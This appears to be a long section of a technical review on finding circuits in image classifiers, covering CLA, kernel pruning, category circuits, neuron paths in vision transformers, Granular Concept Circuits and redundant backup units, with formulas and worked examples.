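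Let $a_m$ be the activation of unit $m$ in one layer and $a_n$ the activation of unit $n$ in the next. For an image $x$, the score of the pair is

$$A(x,m,n)=|a_m|\,\frac{\partial\lVert a_n\rVert_2}{\partial a_m},$$

and CLA averages it over all the images in the concept dataset. Rajaram and colleagues describe the activation as the relevance of the lower unit and the gradient as its effect size. In a convolutional network $a_n$ is a map, and the norm $\lVert a_n\rVert_2$, the square root of the sum of its squared values, turns it into a single number that has a gradient.

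The lower unit's activation is also a map, and the published formula leaves open how to combine its positions. The natural reading is to multiply activation and gradient position by position and add up the products. For a plain convolutional layer with weights $W_{n,m}$, the score on one image is then

$$\sum_p\frac{a_n(p)}{\lVert a_n\rVert_2}\sum_q W_{n,m}(q-p)\,|a_m(q)|,$$

where $p$ runs over the positions of the upper map and $q$ over those of the lower one. In this form, the score is a sum of the same weights that Olah and colleagues read by hand, but each weight counts only to the extent that the image activates both units at the right places. A large weight from a wheel unit to a car unit adds nothing to the score if the concept dataset consists of crocodiles.

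Suppose that, on a set of car photographs, a wheel unit has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 3 with respect to a unit in the next layer, so its score is 2 × 3 = 6. A unit that responds to asphalt may have an activation of 10 on the same photographs, but if its gradient is 0.1, its score is only 1.

CLA's score keeps the sign of the gradient, so a unit that inhibits another gets a negative score. Because CLA selects the highest sums, it tends to leave such units out, even though inhibition can be an important part of a circuit. For example, according to Olah and colleagues, the pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads in InceptionV1's dog-head circuit inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them.

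The other property is that the scores depend on how each unit is scaled. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. However, it doubles the unit's scores with the layer below without changing its scores with the layer above. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore yield different circuits.

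### Selecting the units

The user chooses the layers and a number $k$ of units per layer. CLA computes a table of scores for each pair of neighbouring layers, with a row for every lower unit and a column for every upper unit. It then builds a first guess from the bottom up. In the lowest layer, it selects the $k$ units with the highest total score across the next layer. In each later layer, it selects the $k$ units with the highest total score, counting only scores from the units selected in the layer below.

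CLA then sweeps back and forth through the layers. Going backward, it reselects the units in each layer by their scores with the selected units in the layer above. Going forward, it uses their scores with the selected units in the layer below. It stops when a complete sweep leaves the circuit unchanged.

An invented example with two layers of three units each and $k=2$ shows the procedure. Rows are lower units, columns are upper units, and the scores come from photographs of cars.

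| | Cars | Buses | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Windows | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Glossy surfaces | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The row totals are 8 for wheels, 7 for windows and 9 for glossy surfaces, so CLA starts with glossy surfaces and wheels in the lower layer. Over those two rows, the column totals are 8 for cars, 5 for buses and 4 for water, so CLA selects cars and buses. The four scores inside this circuit add up to 13.

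The first sweep begins with a backward step that sums only the columns for cars and buses. The totals are now 8 for wheels, 7 for windows and 5 for glossy surfaces, so windows replace glossy surfaces. Much of the earlier high total for glossy surfaces came from the water unit, which is not in the circuit. In the forward step, the column sums over wheels and windows are 10, 5 and 0, so the upper units stay the same. The total inside the circuit rises to 15.

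The second sweep gives the same sums as the first: 8, 7 and 5 going backward, then 10, 5 and 0 going forward. The circuit does not change, so the search ends with wheels, windows, cars and buses.

With two layers, no step can lower the total inside the circuit, so the search must stop, ties aside. But it does not always find the best circuit. If the rows of a table are (4, 3, 3), (0, 9, 0) and (0, 0, 0) and $k=1$, CLA starts from the first row because it has the largest total, 10. It then picks the first column and stops with a score of 4, although another pair scores 9. With three or more layers, the search is not even guaranteed to stop. Each step considers only one of the two neighbouring layers, so it can raise the score with that layer while lowering the score with the other, and one can construct tables on which the sweeps alternate between two circuits forever. Rajaram and colleagues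 do not mention this happening in practice.

### Recovering the car circuit

Rajaram and colleagues first tested CLA on the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had traced by hand. They ran it on layers mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d of InceptionV1 with $k=5$. Their concept dataset had 100 car photographs, 25 from each of four ImageNet classes.

The resulting circuit has 15 units, including all four that Olah and colleagues had found by hand, three in mixed4b and the car unit in mixed4c. Five channels picked at random from the 512 in mixed4b would include all three of the hand-found ones about once in 2.2 million tries, so chance does not explain the match. But the two methods are not fully independent, because the gradients in CLA depend on the same weights that Olah and colleagues used to find these units.

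The other 11 units are new. Rajaram and colleagues consider all of them car detectors, based on the photographs that activate each unit most. This is hard to reconcile with the superposition of cars and dogs that Olah and colleagues reported in mixed4d. CLA cannot settle the matter because it computes its scores from car photographs alone, so a unit that also responds to dogs may look the same as one that responds only to cars.

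In an appendix, Rajaram and colleagues tested whether the circuit matters to the output. On photographs of sports cars, they replaced the activations along every path in the circuit with activations from a random photograph of a banana. They then measured the change in the class probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)},$$

which is zero if the two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ are the same and grows as they move apart. Patching the CLA circuit changed the output more than patching random units, units with large weights, or units chosen by their attribution to the logits for the car classes. The team interprets this as a more complete removal of the concept. But the divergence increases with any change in the probabilities, including general confusion, so on its own it does not show that the network lost the concept of a car and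 nothing else.

### CatFish, a dataset with known parts

Nobody knows in advance which intermediate concepts a network trained on ImageNet uses. Rajaram and colleagues therefore made a dataset, CatFish, in which they could control the concepts. It has 20 classes, each combining two of ten ImageNet classes: tabby cat, tench (a fish), sports car, hot pot, shopping cart, petri dish, pajama, loafer, joystick and guillotine. An image of the class tabby-pajama, for example, contains one photograph of a tabby and one of pajamas. Each photograph is 100 by 100 pixels, and the two are placed without overlap on a plain 300-by-300-pixel background in the average colour of ImageNet.

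The team generated 3,000 training images per class (60,000 total) and drew the validation and test images from separate photographs. They then fine-tuned InceptionV1, pretrained on ImageNet, to recognise the CatFish classes. Such a network can identify tabby-pajama by detecting a tabby and pajamas separately in an intermediate layer and combining the results.

To find the circuit for a single concept, the team ran CLA on 25 images that contained the concept twice, such as two tabbies, and searched the last three layers of the network. They compared the resulting units with random units, the units with the highest activations on the same images, and the units with the largest weights.

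#### Cutting the connections

Their test, edge pruning, removes only the connections from the circuit's units in its first layer to its units in the second:

1. Run the network normally and save the activations of both layers.
2. Set the circuit's units in the first layer to zero.
3. Compute the second layer from these altered activations.
4. In the second layer, give every unit outside the circuit its saved value back.
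5. Continue through the rest of the network as usual and record the output.

Suppose a unit in the second layer receives 4 from a tabby unit in the circuit and 3 from a unit outside it. Turning off the tabby unit reduces this input from 7 to 3 if the receiving unit belongs to the circuit. If the receiving unit lies outside the circuit, step 4 restores its original activation. The circuit's first-layer units therefore still contribute to the rest of the network through other connections.

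This makes edge pruning a fairly precise intervention, but it tests only part of the circuit. The CatFish circuits have three layers, and edge pruning never intervenes on the units that CLA selected in the third. Rajaram and colleagues define a second procedure, circuit pruning, to remove a whole circuit, and they use it to stop written words from misleading CLIP about the colour of traffic lights. It sets the circuit's units to zero in every layer and restores all the other units to their saved values. However, if no connections bypass the last of these layers, restoring the other units there cancels the effects of the changes in earlier layers, so the output is the same as if only the circuit's units in the last layer had been set to zero.

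#### What happened to the predictions

For each concept, Rajaram and colleagues divided the 20 classes into those that contain it and those that do not, and measured accuracy on both groups. If a circuit represents tabbies, pruning it should lower accuracy on the classes with a tabby but not on the others.

Pruning random units or units with large weights barely changed accuracy. Pruning the most active units significantly lowered accuracy on the classes with the concept, and pruning the CLA circuit lowered it much more. Both of these methods slightly raised accuracy on the remaining classes, since the network made fewer false predictions of classes with the concept. This is evidence that the pruned units were specific to the concept, because cutting connections that the network needs for every image would have lowered accuracy on all classes.

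The CLA circuits overlapped little with the most active units. Rajaram and colleagues conclude that some units activate strongly on images of a concept but have little effect on the output, and that the gradient in the score filters them out. For example, a unit that responds to the plain background would be active on every CatFish image, although the background carries no information about the class.

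The comparisons do not show which part of the method produces the improvement, because they include neither a version of CLA without the sweeps nor one that ranks units by gradient alone. The rule based on weights is also a weak substitute for the hand method, because weights alone carry no information about the target concept, while the hand method started from a unit already known to respond to cars.

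The outputs after pruning are more informative than the accuracy. When the team pruned the sports car circuit and showed the network images of the class sportscar-loafer, the network spread its probability roughly evenly over the classes that contain a loafer. It could still recognise the loafer but apparently had no information about the other photograph. Random damage would be unlikely to produce this pattern, and a partial loss of the sports car concept would leave sportscar-loafer ahead of the other loafer classes.

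The even spread also helps to interpret the fall in accuracy. Five CatFish classes contain a loafer, so a network that can no longer detect the sports car and guesses among those five will still be right about one time in five. The sports car appears in four classes, and its partners in them appear in five, five, three and four classes, so the same calculation gives an average accuracy of about 25%. An accuracy well below this would suggest that pruning had damaged more than the one concept.

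Rajaram and colleagues also pruned tabby circuits of different sizes. The probability of the correct class fell gradually as the circuits grew, which suggests that many units contribute to the concept. If so, there is no natural boundary between the tabby circuit and the rest of the network, and the researcher must choose the circuit's size.

#### Circuits for whole classes

To find out how the network combines two concepts, the team ran CLA again on 25 images from a composite class. They compared the tabby-pajama circuit, which has $2k$ units per layer, to the union of the tabby and pajama circuits, which have $k$ units per layer each. The overlap was high across the classes. The tabby-pajama and tabby-joystick circuits shared five units over three layers, and the photographs that activate these units most strongly show tabbies.

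Rajaram and colleagues suggest that the concept circuits directly combine to form the class circuits. The overlap is consistent with this, but some of it would occur even if the circuits did not combine. An image of tabby-pajama contains a tabby and pajamas in separate places, so it activates the units that respond to each, and CLA is likely to give those units high scores for the composite image too. The comparison only counts shared units, so showing that the network combines them to form its answer would require intervening on the class circuits.

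### How much the circuit depends on its size

Since CLA starts over for each value of $k$, a circuit with 55 units per layer could differ greatly from one with 50. Rajaram and colleagues measured the overlap between circuits of successive sizes and found that it never fell below 0.85. The overlap cannot reach 1 because the larger circuit has more units. For 50 and 55 units per layer, the maximum is 50/55, or about 0.91, and an overlap of 0.85 means that roughly 48 of the 50 units reappear. The choice of $k$ mattered more only at very small sizes.

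High overlap is expected because every circuit comes from the same table of scores. If CLA ranked the units once and took the top $k$, each circuit would contain all the smaller ones. The overlap therefore shows that the sweeps seldom change the ranking, but the circuit could still change with a different set of photographs. Anani and colleagues found this kind of instability in other methods that keep a fixed share of the units in each layer.

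### Limits of the method

Rajaram and colleagues name the circuit's rigid shape as the main limitation. The algorithm accepts a different $k$ for each layer, but the user has to set these numbers and cannot tell from the procedure whether they are right. If mixed4c had only one unit for cars, CLA with $k=5$ would still return five units. Every unit in a layer is also connected to every unit in the next. The car circuit has 50 such connections, 25 for each pair of neighbouring layers, and CLA scores them but does not remove the weak ones.

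CLA produces one circuit for each concept dataset. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, object that this merges whatever concepts the images share. A set of car photographs may have roads and sky in common as well as wheels, and CLA's score does not compare them with pictures of empty roads. Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a well-defined set of images, and they list splitting its result into several circuits as future work. Even so, in Kwon, Lee and Choi's own comparison, CLA's highest-ranked connections affected the output slightly more than those ranked highest by their method.

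The experiments on InceptionV1 cover only three layers at a time. In the car test, the circuit begins with units that already respond to wheels and windows, so it does not show how the network recognises a wheel. CatFish is also an easier test than ordinary photographs, because its concepts occupy separate squares on a plain background and the training rewards the network for treating them as separate parts. In a street scene, a car overlaps with its surroundings and usually appears with the same kinds of objects. The paper's evidence from a network trained only on ImageNet is limited to one concept, the car.

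All these tests remove or replace parts of the circuit, so they test whether those parts are necessary. Rajaram and colleagues did not run a circuit alone to see whether it was sufficient. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) runs this kind of test on three vision transformers with 1,500 ImageNet photographs. Its circuits consist of features that a separate model, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the activations of each layer. The test measures how much of the logit for the correct class, relative to the average logit, remains when only the circuit is active. The paper calls this faithfulness and averages it over circuits of different sizes.

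On a vision transformer trained with ImageNet labels, CLA reached 56.3%, compared with 30.2% for random circuits and 94.1% for the paper's own method, which uses the gradient of the class logit as well as the gradients between layers. On CLIP, the figures were 36.7%, 27.0% and 82.3%. CLA did better when the test removed the circuit. On the first network, this lowered the logit by 92.5%, though removing a random circuit lowered it by 78.1%.

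The comparison used a version of CLA rebuilt from the published pseudocode, because no public code was found, and applied it to a different architecture and a different kind of unit. Its numbers therefore don't directly evaluate the original experiments. The method proposed alongside the comparison also corrects the noisy gradients of vision transformers, and it scored 74.2% without this correction.

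CLA did slightly better on one measure in the same comparison. When the researchers switched off a circuit's features in one layer, the activations of its features in later layers fell by an average of 57.2% for CLA and 54.5% for their own method. They attribute both results to the CLA score, which measures only a unit's effect on the next layer. A unit can strongly affect the next layer without affecting the class, for instance if later layers don't use the feature it helps to compute.

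## Finding circuits by pruning and by switching units off

CLA builds a circuit by selecting units with high scores. Pruning instead starts with the whole network and removes connections until few remain beyond those needed for one behaviour. Direct ablation uses no gradients. A program switches off one unit at a time and records which units in the next layer lose activation.

### Keeping the kernels that one feature needs

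The car circuit that Olah and colleagues traced by hand leaves out most of the connections into the car unit. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, asked what justifies leaving them out and how much of the unit's behaviour the simplified circuit preserves. Their method takes one feature, usually a single channel, and looks for a small part of the network, starting from the pixels, that reproduces the feature's activations.

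They remove kernels. A kernel is the small grid of weights that connects one channel to another channel in the next layer, so the result is an edge-based circuit. Let $\theta$ be the full set of kernels and $f(\theta;x)$ the feature's activation on image $x$. The goal is a reduced set $\bar\theta$, with at most $\kappa$ kernels, that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|f(\theta;x_i)-f(\bar\theta;x_i)\big| .$$

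Each kernel either keeps its trained weights or becomes zero. Engineers who prune a network to save computation usually retrain what is left, but Hamblin and colleagues do not, because they want to find circuits that already exist in the network.

There are far too many subsets to try, so they score every kernel separately and keep the $\kappa$ highest. They tested three scoring rules from research on network compression, replacing the training loss in each with the feature $f$:

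- ActGrad uses the map $a$ that the kernel alone contributes to the upper channel. Its score is $\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\big|a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\big|$, where $H$ and $W$ are the map's height and width. Each term estimates how much $f$ would change if that one value became zero.
- SNIP applies the same idea to the kernel's weights. Its score is $\frac{1}{K_hK_w}\sum_{h,w}\big|w_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{h,w}}\big|$, where $K_h$ and $K_w$ are the kernel's height and width.
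- FORCE removes kernels in ten rounds and recomputes the SNIP scores after each. To get from 12,864 kernels to 13, it discards about half of the remaining ones every time.

ActGrad and SNIP are closely related because, without the absolute values and the averaging, both sums would equal the rate at which $f$ changes as one scales the whole kernel. Because of the absolute values, a strongly inhibitory kernel also gets a high score, whereas CLA tends to leave inhibition out.

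### How few kernels are enough

Hamblin and colleagues pruned circuits for 60 random channels in each of several ImageNet networks, including AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18. They scored the kernels on 2,000 images and measured the correlation between the circuit's activations and the original ones. The three gradient-based rules performed about equally well, though ActGrad was slightly better in some cases. All three did better than a rule that kept the kernels with the largest weights.

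They also fine-tuned a version of AlexNet to push entire kernels towards zero, which lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 56.6% to 53.0%. In this network, all 896 channels of the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 when half of the relevant kernels remained. As more kernels were removed, the results varied more between channels, and a few channels were preserved with only 0.1% of their kernels.

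With 1% of the kernels left, 5.7% of the circuits no longer had any path from the image to the feature. That share rose to 29.8% with 0.5% of the kernels left and 80.7% with 0.1% left. The correlation is a lenient measure because it ignores changes in the overall size of the activations. The team also computed it on the same 2,000 images it had used to calculate the scores.

When extreme pruning works, one can draw the complete circuit. Channel 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer depends on 12,864 kernels, but keeping just 13 of them produced activations highly correlated with the original ones. The strongest connections in the diagram effectively check for a magenta dot in the middle right of the channel's window, although the channel's feature visualisation suggests something much more complicated.

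Which kernels a circuit contains still depends on technical choices. When the team kept 10% of the kernels for 20 AlexNet channels, the circuits included almost every kernel in the first layer. After they rescaled the scores within each layer, the same procedure kept only 35–60% of the first layer. Rescaling improved the match to the original activations for some channels and worsened it for others.

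### Splitting a feature into parts

Because the scores depend on the images, a researcher can also prune for one kind of image at a time. This is a way to test whether a polysemantic unit detects one hidden property that its images share or combines separate computations.

Hamblin and colleagues examined a channel in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer that responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They pruned one circuit to preserve the channel's response to terriers and another to preserve its response to cylinders. As the circuits shrank, each lost the response to the other category well before it lost the response it was pruned to preserve. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels, which detect simple patterns such as edges, and diverged in later layers.

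Pruning for any set of images might produce a circuit that works best on that set, so the team repeated the experiment after dividing the terrier and cylinder images at random into two mixed groups. The resulting circuits overlapped heavily, and each preserved the responses to both groups equally well. This supports the view that the channel combines separate computations. A channel that responds to monkey faces and written text split in the same way.

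Pruning also split some features without obvious unrelated meanings into separate circuits. A channel that appears to detect concentric circles responded to quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and orientations. A circuit pruned to preserve the channel's response to a single arc still responded to arcs of other sizes at that orientation, but not to arcs at other orientations. Two such circuits for arcs at different orientations had an overlap below 0.1. Right-angled corners inhibited the channel, and pruning also split this inhibition into separate circuits by angle.

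These experiments show that a small part of the network can reproduce a response, but the intact network may not use that part to produce it. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) reports that pruning can select units that were inactive on the original image.

### Circuits for whole categories

The same approach works for a network's final output. In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extracted one circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 ImageNet classes. They multiplied activations by gradients and averaged the scores over images of the class. They found that four images were enough for a stable ranking.

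To decide when to stop pruning, they developed a measure called circuit substitution accuracy. They replace the logit of one class with the value from the pruned circuit and leave the other 999 logits unchanged. The measure is the share of images of that class that the network then classifies correctly, minus the share of other images that it wrongly assigns to the class. Since pruning can shift a logit as a whole, they also fit one constant to shift it back.

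On new images, the circuits had an average substitution accuracy of 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the full network. Andrade and Konkle report an average sparsity of 45.3% but don't specify whether this is the share of connections kept or removed. Either way, the circuits keep about half of the connections on average. Most pairs of classes used very similar circuits.

A conference poster from the same group, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025), reports much smaller circuits. A median of 5.0% of the connections was enough for 85% of the full network's substitution accuracy. Pruning often raised accuracy above the full network's. At its peak, the median was 188% of the full network's accuracy, with 13.3% of the connections left.

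A circuit that recognises a class much better than the full network is not faithful, because it fails to reproduce the network's errors. The team hypothesises that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between interfering pathways. The scoring rule may also contribute to the improved recognition. If the scores keep their sign, pruning from the lowest score upwards removes the most inhibitory connections first, which leaves mainly connections that support the class.

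A follow-up, *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* (Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez, 2026), addresses this imbalance by pruning positive and negative connections separately. It also lets the amount of pruning differ between layers. The resulting circuits needed 6% of the network and were 2% more accurate than the full network. They kept about 93% of the weights in the first layer, so early processing is largely common to all classes. They kept only 5.2% in the sixth layer, where the median connection belonged to three of the 1,000 circuits. The 6% figure mostly reflects the later, fully connected layers, which contain more than 90% of AlexNet's weights.

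Pruning a network for general use does not produce this kind of separation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that ordinary pruning made the weights of a vision transformer more modular but did not shrink its class circuits or make them share fewer components.

### One neuron per layer in vision transformers

In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for a much smaller object, a path with one MLP neuron in each layer. They first ranked neurons individually in two transformers of nearly identical design, one trained with labels from the start and the other first trained to fill in missing parts of images. The most important neurons were in nearly opposite layers of the two networks. Such a ranking can select no neurons from some layers, so it can't describe how information gets from the image to the output.

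Their Joint Attribution Score extends integrated gradients to several neurons at once. Let $\bar w_1,\dots,\bar w_N$ be the activations of the chosen neurons and $F$ the probability of the image's class. The method scales all of the activations together from zero to their real values and accumulates the gradients:

$$\mathrm{JAS}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bar w_n\int_0^1\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{\partial F(\alpha\bar w_1,\dots,\alpha\bar w_N)}{\partial w_l}\,d\alpha .$$

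The search starts with the highest-scoring neuron in the first layer. In each later layer, it adds the neuron that gives the whole path so far the highest score.

Unlike integrated gradients, this score is not complete, because the formula multiplies each activation by the gradients of all the neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations 1 and 3 and constant gradients 0.02 and 0.01. Setting both activations to zero would lower the probability by 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05, but the score is (1 + 3) × (0.02 + 0.01) = 0.12. On ViT-L-32, the largest network tested, the average score was 1.0086, more than a probability can change. The score can rank paths, but it can't measure how much of the output a path accounts for.

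Interventions on the neurons are better evidence. Wang and colleagues set each path to zero or doubled it, and compared the effect on accuracy with the effect for paths chosen by two other methods that also pick one neuron per layer. One method picks the most active neuron, and the other, Influence Pattern, uses integrated gradients along a path of inputs.

| Network | Most active, set to zero | Influence Pattern, set to zero | Neuron path, set to zero | Neuron path, doubled |
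|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07% | −0.50% | −2.40% | +2.04% |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15% | −1.24% | −3.81% | +3.06% |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16% | −1.41% | −5.28% | +5.02% |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80% | −15.67% | −26.50% | +7.28% |

Twelve of the 36,864 MLP neurons in ViT-B-16 have a measurable effect, but the network still classifies most images correctly without them. MAE-B-16, which was first trained on incomplete images, depends far more on its paths. The gains from doubling cannot be used to improve a classifier, because the search uses the correct label to choose the neurons.

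Paths for images of the same class often shared neurons, and similar classes had similar paths. In another test, the team kept the most frequent neurons for each class and switched off a random share of the others. Accuracy was highest when they protected five neurons per layer and declined when they protected more. The paths include no attention heads, although only the attention blocks move information between patches.

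### Granular Concept Circuits

Granular Concept Circuits, a method by Kwon and colleagues, uses ablation instead of gradients. It takes a photograph and returns several circuits, each intended to represent one concept in the photograph.

Two scores determine whether a unit in one layer connects to a unit in the next. The first is the Neuron Sensitivity Score. Let $a_j$ be the activation of unit $j$ in the upper layer, and $a_j^{(-c)}$ its activation after the program has set unit $c$ in the lower layer to zero. Then

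$$S_{NS}(c,j)=\frac{\max\big(0,\;a_j-a_j^{(-c)}\big)}{\sum_{j'}\max\big(0,\;a_{j'}-a_{j'}^{(-c)}\big)} .$$

If switching off a wheel unit lowers a car unit from 5 to 2, lowers a bus unit from 3 to 2 and raises a dog unit, the drops are 3, 1 and 0, and the scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. As with CLA, connections that inhibit the upper unit are excluded. Because of the division, the scores would be the same if the drops were a thousand times smaller, so $S_{NS}$ measures how a unit's influence is distributed across the upper units rather than how large it is.

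A unit can depend on another that seems to represent something unrelated. The Semantic Flow Score is meant to exclude such pairs:

$$S_{SF}=\frac{|\mathcal S_{\mathrm{src}}\cap\mathcal S_{\mathrm{tgt}}|}{|\mathcal S_{\mathrm{src}}|},$$

where $\mathcal S_{\mathrm{src}}$ and $\mathcal S_{\mathrm{tgt}}$ are the sets of images that most strongly activate the lower and the upper unit. If four of the wheel unit's top ten images are also among the car unit's top ten, the score is 0.4. This makes circuits easier to read, but it can exclude real connections. A polysemantic unit that uses wheels to detect cars may respond even more strongly to cats, and then its top images will contain few wheels. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a strict threshold carries this risk.

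#### The forward search

The search starts from root units, which are those whose activation on the photograph ranks in the top 1% across all images in the dataset. From each root, it proceeds as follows:

1. Switch off the root and compute both scores for every unit in the next layer.
2. Keep the units whose sensitivity score is exceptionally high. The cut-off comes from peaks-over-threshold, a statistical method that models the upper tail of a distribution. Kwon and colleagues recommend starting the tail at the 90th to 95th percentile.
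3. Of these, keep the units whose semantic score is at least the average for the layer.
4. Repeat from each new unit until no further connection passes both tests.

The method found 17 circuits in ResNet-50 for a photograph of a scoreboard, including one for the sky in the background, one for flags and one for clocks. A circuit for a peacock went from blue tones in general to blue scales and then to blue patterns on decorative objects. The method can also find circuits that several photographs share, such as one for wheels in pictures of tanks, minibuses and moving vans.

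The search only runs forward, so a circuit contains the units that a root unit feeds into, but not the units that feed into the root. It also tests only one layer at a time, and even if each unit in a chain depends on the one before it, the output may not depend on the root. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of a hiker who ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him. He survives because he ducked, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller expects chains like this to be common in neural networks, where many routes connect any two distant units. But he also argues that a method that keeps only units with a clear effect on the output can miss how the network builds its intermediate features.

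#### Switching the circuits off

Kwon and colleagues therefore also tested how switching off the circuits affects the output. They did this for 100 random ImageNet photographs and, for comparison, switched off equal numbers of random units and of units outside the circuits. The table gives the average logit in each case.

| Network | Intact | Circuits off | Random units off | Outside units off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
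| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The circuits matter in all four networks, though much more in the ResNets than in MobileNetV3, where switching them off caused less than twice the loss from switching off random units. The experiment measures whether the circuits are necessary, although Kwon and colleagues describe them as faithful and complete. Switching off a few units outside a circuit leaves most of the network running, so the experiment does not show that the circuit would be sufficient alone. The random baseline is also easy to beat, because the roots are unusually active on the photograph. A comparison with equally many highly active units would show how much the search adds.

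For transformers, the team measured accuracy, because normalisation can hide changes in the logits. Switching off the circuits lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 58.5% in a standard vision transformer, from 81.9% to 36.9% in Swin, a variant with local attention, and from 62.2% to 23.8% in CLIP. Switching off random units lowered it by at most 2.4 percentage points.

Loosening the cut-off for the sensitivity score admits more units. Kwon and colleagues describe the effect on the ResNet-50 result as small, but the logit fell to between 6.4 and 6.9 with cut-offs at the 95th, 90th and 70th percentiles, and only to 10.42 at the 80th. They do not explain the exception.

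"Automatic discovery of visual circuits" tested individual connections in the last block of ResNet-50, adding or removing them in order of their sensitivity scores. CLA did slightly better in this comparison, with steeper curves, and the missing information about size may be part of the reason.

#### The user study and a misread dog

Thirty-three people rated the circuits out of 5. The average scores were 3.65 for relevance to the photograph, 4.0 for covering its different concepts, and 4.45 for capturing what several photographs have in common. Kwon and colleagues suggest that relevance scored lowest because some circuits represent the background. More than 90% of the participants found the connections appropriate, and 70% preferred the circuits to those of the Visual Concept Connectome, which uses groups of units instead of single ones. The ratings show that people can make sense of the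 circuits, but a circuit that makes sense to them may still contribute little to the network's decision.

In one case study, ResNet-50 misclassified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. The team extracted the circuits from the last block, switched off or doubled the units in each, and recorded the logit for schipperke. This logit rose most when they switched off a circuit whose example images resembled soccer balls, or when they doubled one associated with schipperkes.

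The first result is more informative because it identifies a part of the network that worked against the correct answer. One would expect a gain from amplifying schipperke units on almost any photograph. Kwon and colleagues report the change in the logit but not whether the network then classified the dog correctly, and they present only this one example.

### When units back each other up

Kwon and colleagues switch off one unit at a time because there are too many combinations to test. This can miss units that do the same job, just as occlusion misses redundant evidence in an image. Suppose a car unit outputs $\min(1,a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the contributions of two wheel units and both equal 0.8. Switching off either one only lowers the output from 1 to 0.8, but switching off both lowers it to 0. Gradients are even less informative here because both are zero, so ActGrad would prune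 both units as irrelevant.

FORCE can avoid this mistake if it removes the two units in different rounds. After it removes the first, the gradient for the second is 1 and the second unit's score rises to 0.8. FORCE did no better than ActGrad in the experiments by Hamblin and colleagues, which suggests either that such cases had little effect on the channels they tested or that FORCE removed the backups in the same round.

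Researchers have observed this kind of redundancy in trained image classifiers. In an experiment on handwritten digits in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), removing a certain pair of units made the network misclassify more than half of the images in one class that it had classified correctly after losing either unit alone.

Transformers can also compensate actively. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a language model in which removing one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, so dropout cannot be the only cause of this compensation.

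*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this can mislead a researcher. GPT-2 small, a language model, has three attention heads that help it choose the right name in sentences where one person gives something to another. Removing all three changed the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, which was originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

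They prove that a backup can have exactly the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a unit that does nothing. No score based on these three quantities can then tell them apart. Their remedy is to measure each candidate $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set $\mathcal S$ of main units:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(\mathcal S)=\mathcal E(u\text{ removed after }\mathcal S)-\mathcal E(u\text{ removed alone}),$$

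where $\mathcal E$ is the size of the change in the output. With the raw change in output as $\mathcal E$, the second wheel unit in the example above scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best of the scores computed on the intact model. A researcher has to know the main units before looking for their backups, however.

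The amount of redundancy varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that process both images and text, and focuses on attention heads that favour an answer from prior knowledge over what the image shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 such heads together changed some of the model's answers, and in 85.5% of those cases no single head's removal would have changed the answer. The figure was 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

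## Circuits built from concepts instead of single neurons

If a channel responds to both watermarks and whiskers, a heat map can't show which one it detected. A node-based circuit has to include the whole channel or leave it out, so a circuit for pumas that includes the channel also includes a watermark detector, and ablating the circuit removes both the whisker and watermark detectors. An edge-based circuit can keep only the incoming connections that detect whiskers, but the channel still passes a single number to later layers, whatever caused it.

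Several methods therefore look for components that correspond more closely to single concepts. These components are easier to name than channels, but most are not part of the network's designed architecture.

### Separate heat maps for separate channels

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) keeps the network's own channels and changes only the heat map. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, built it on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of a logit backwards from layer to layer. CRP adds a mask to the backward pass:

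$$R_i(x\mid\theta)=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}a_{i'}w_{i'j}}\;m_j\,R_j(x\mid\theta),$$

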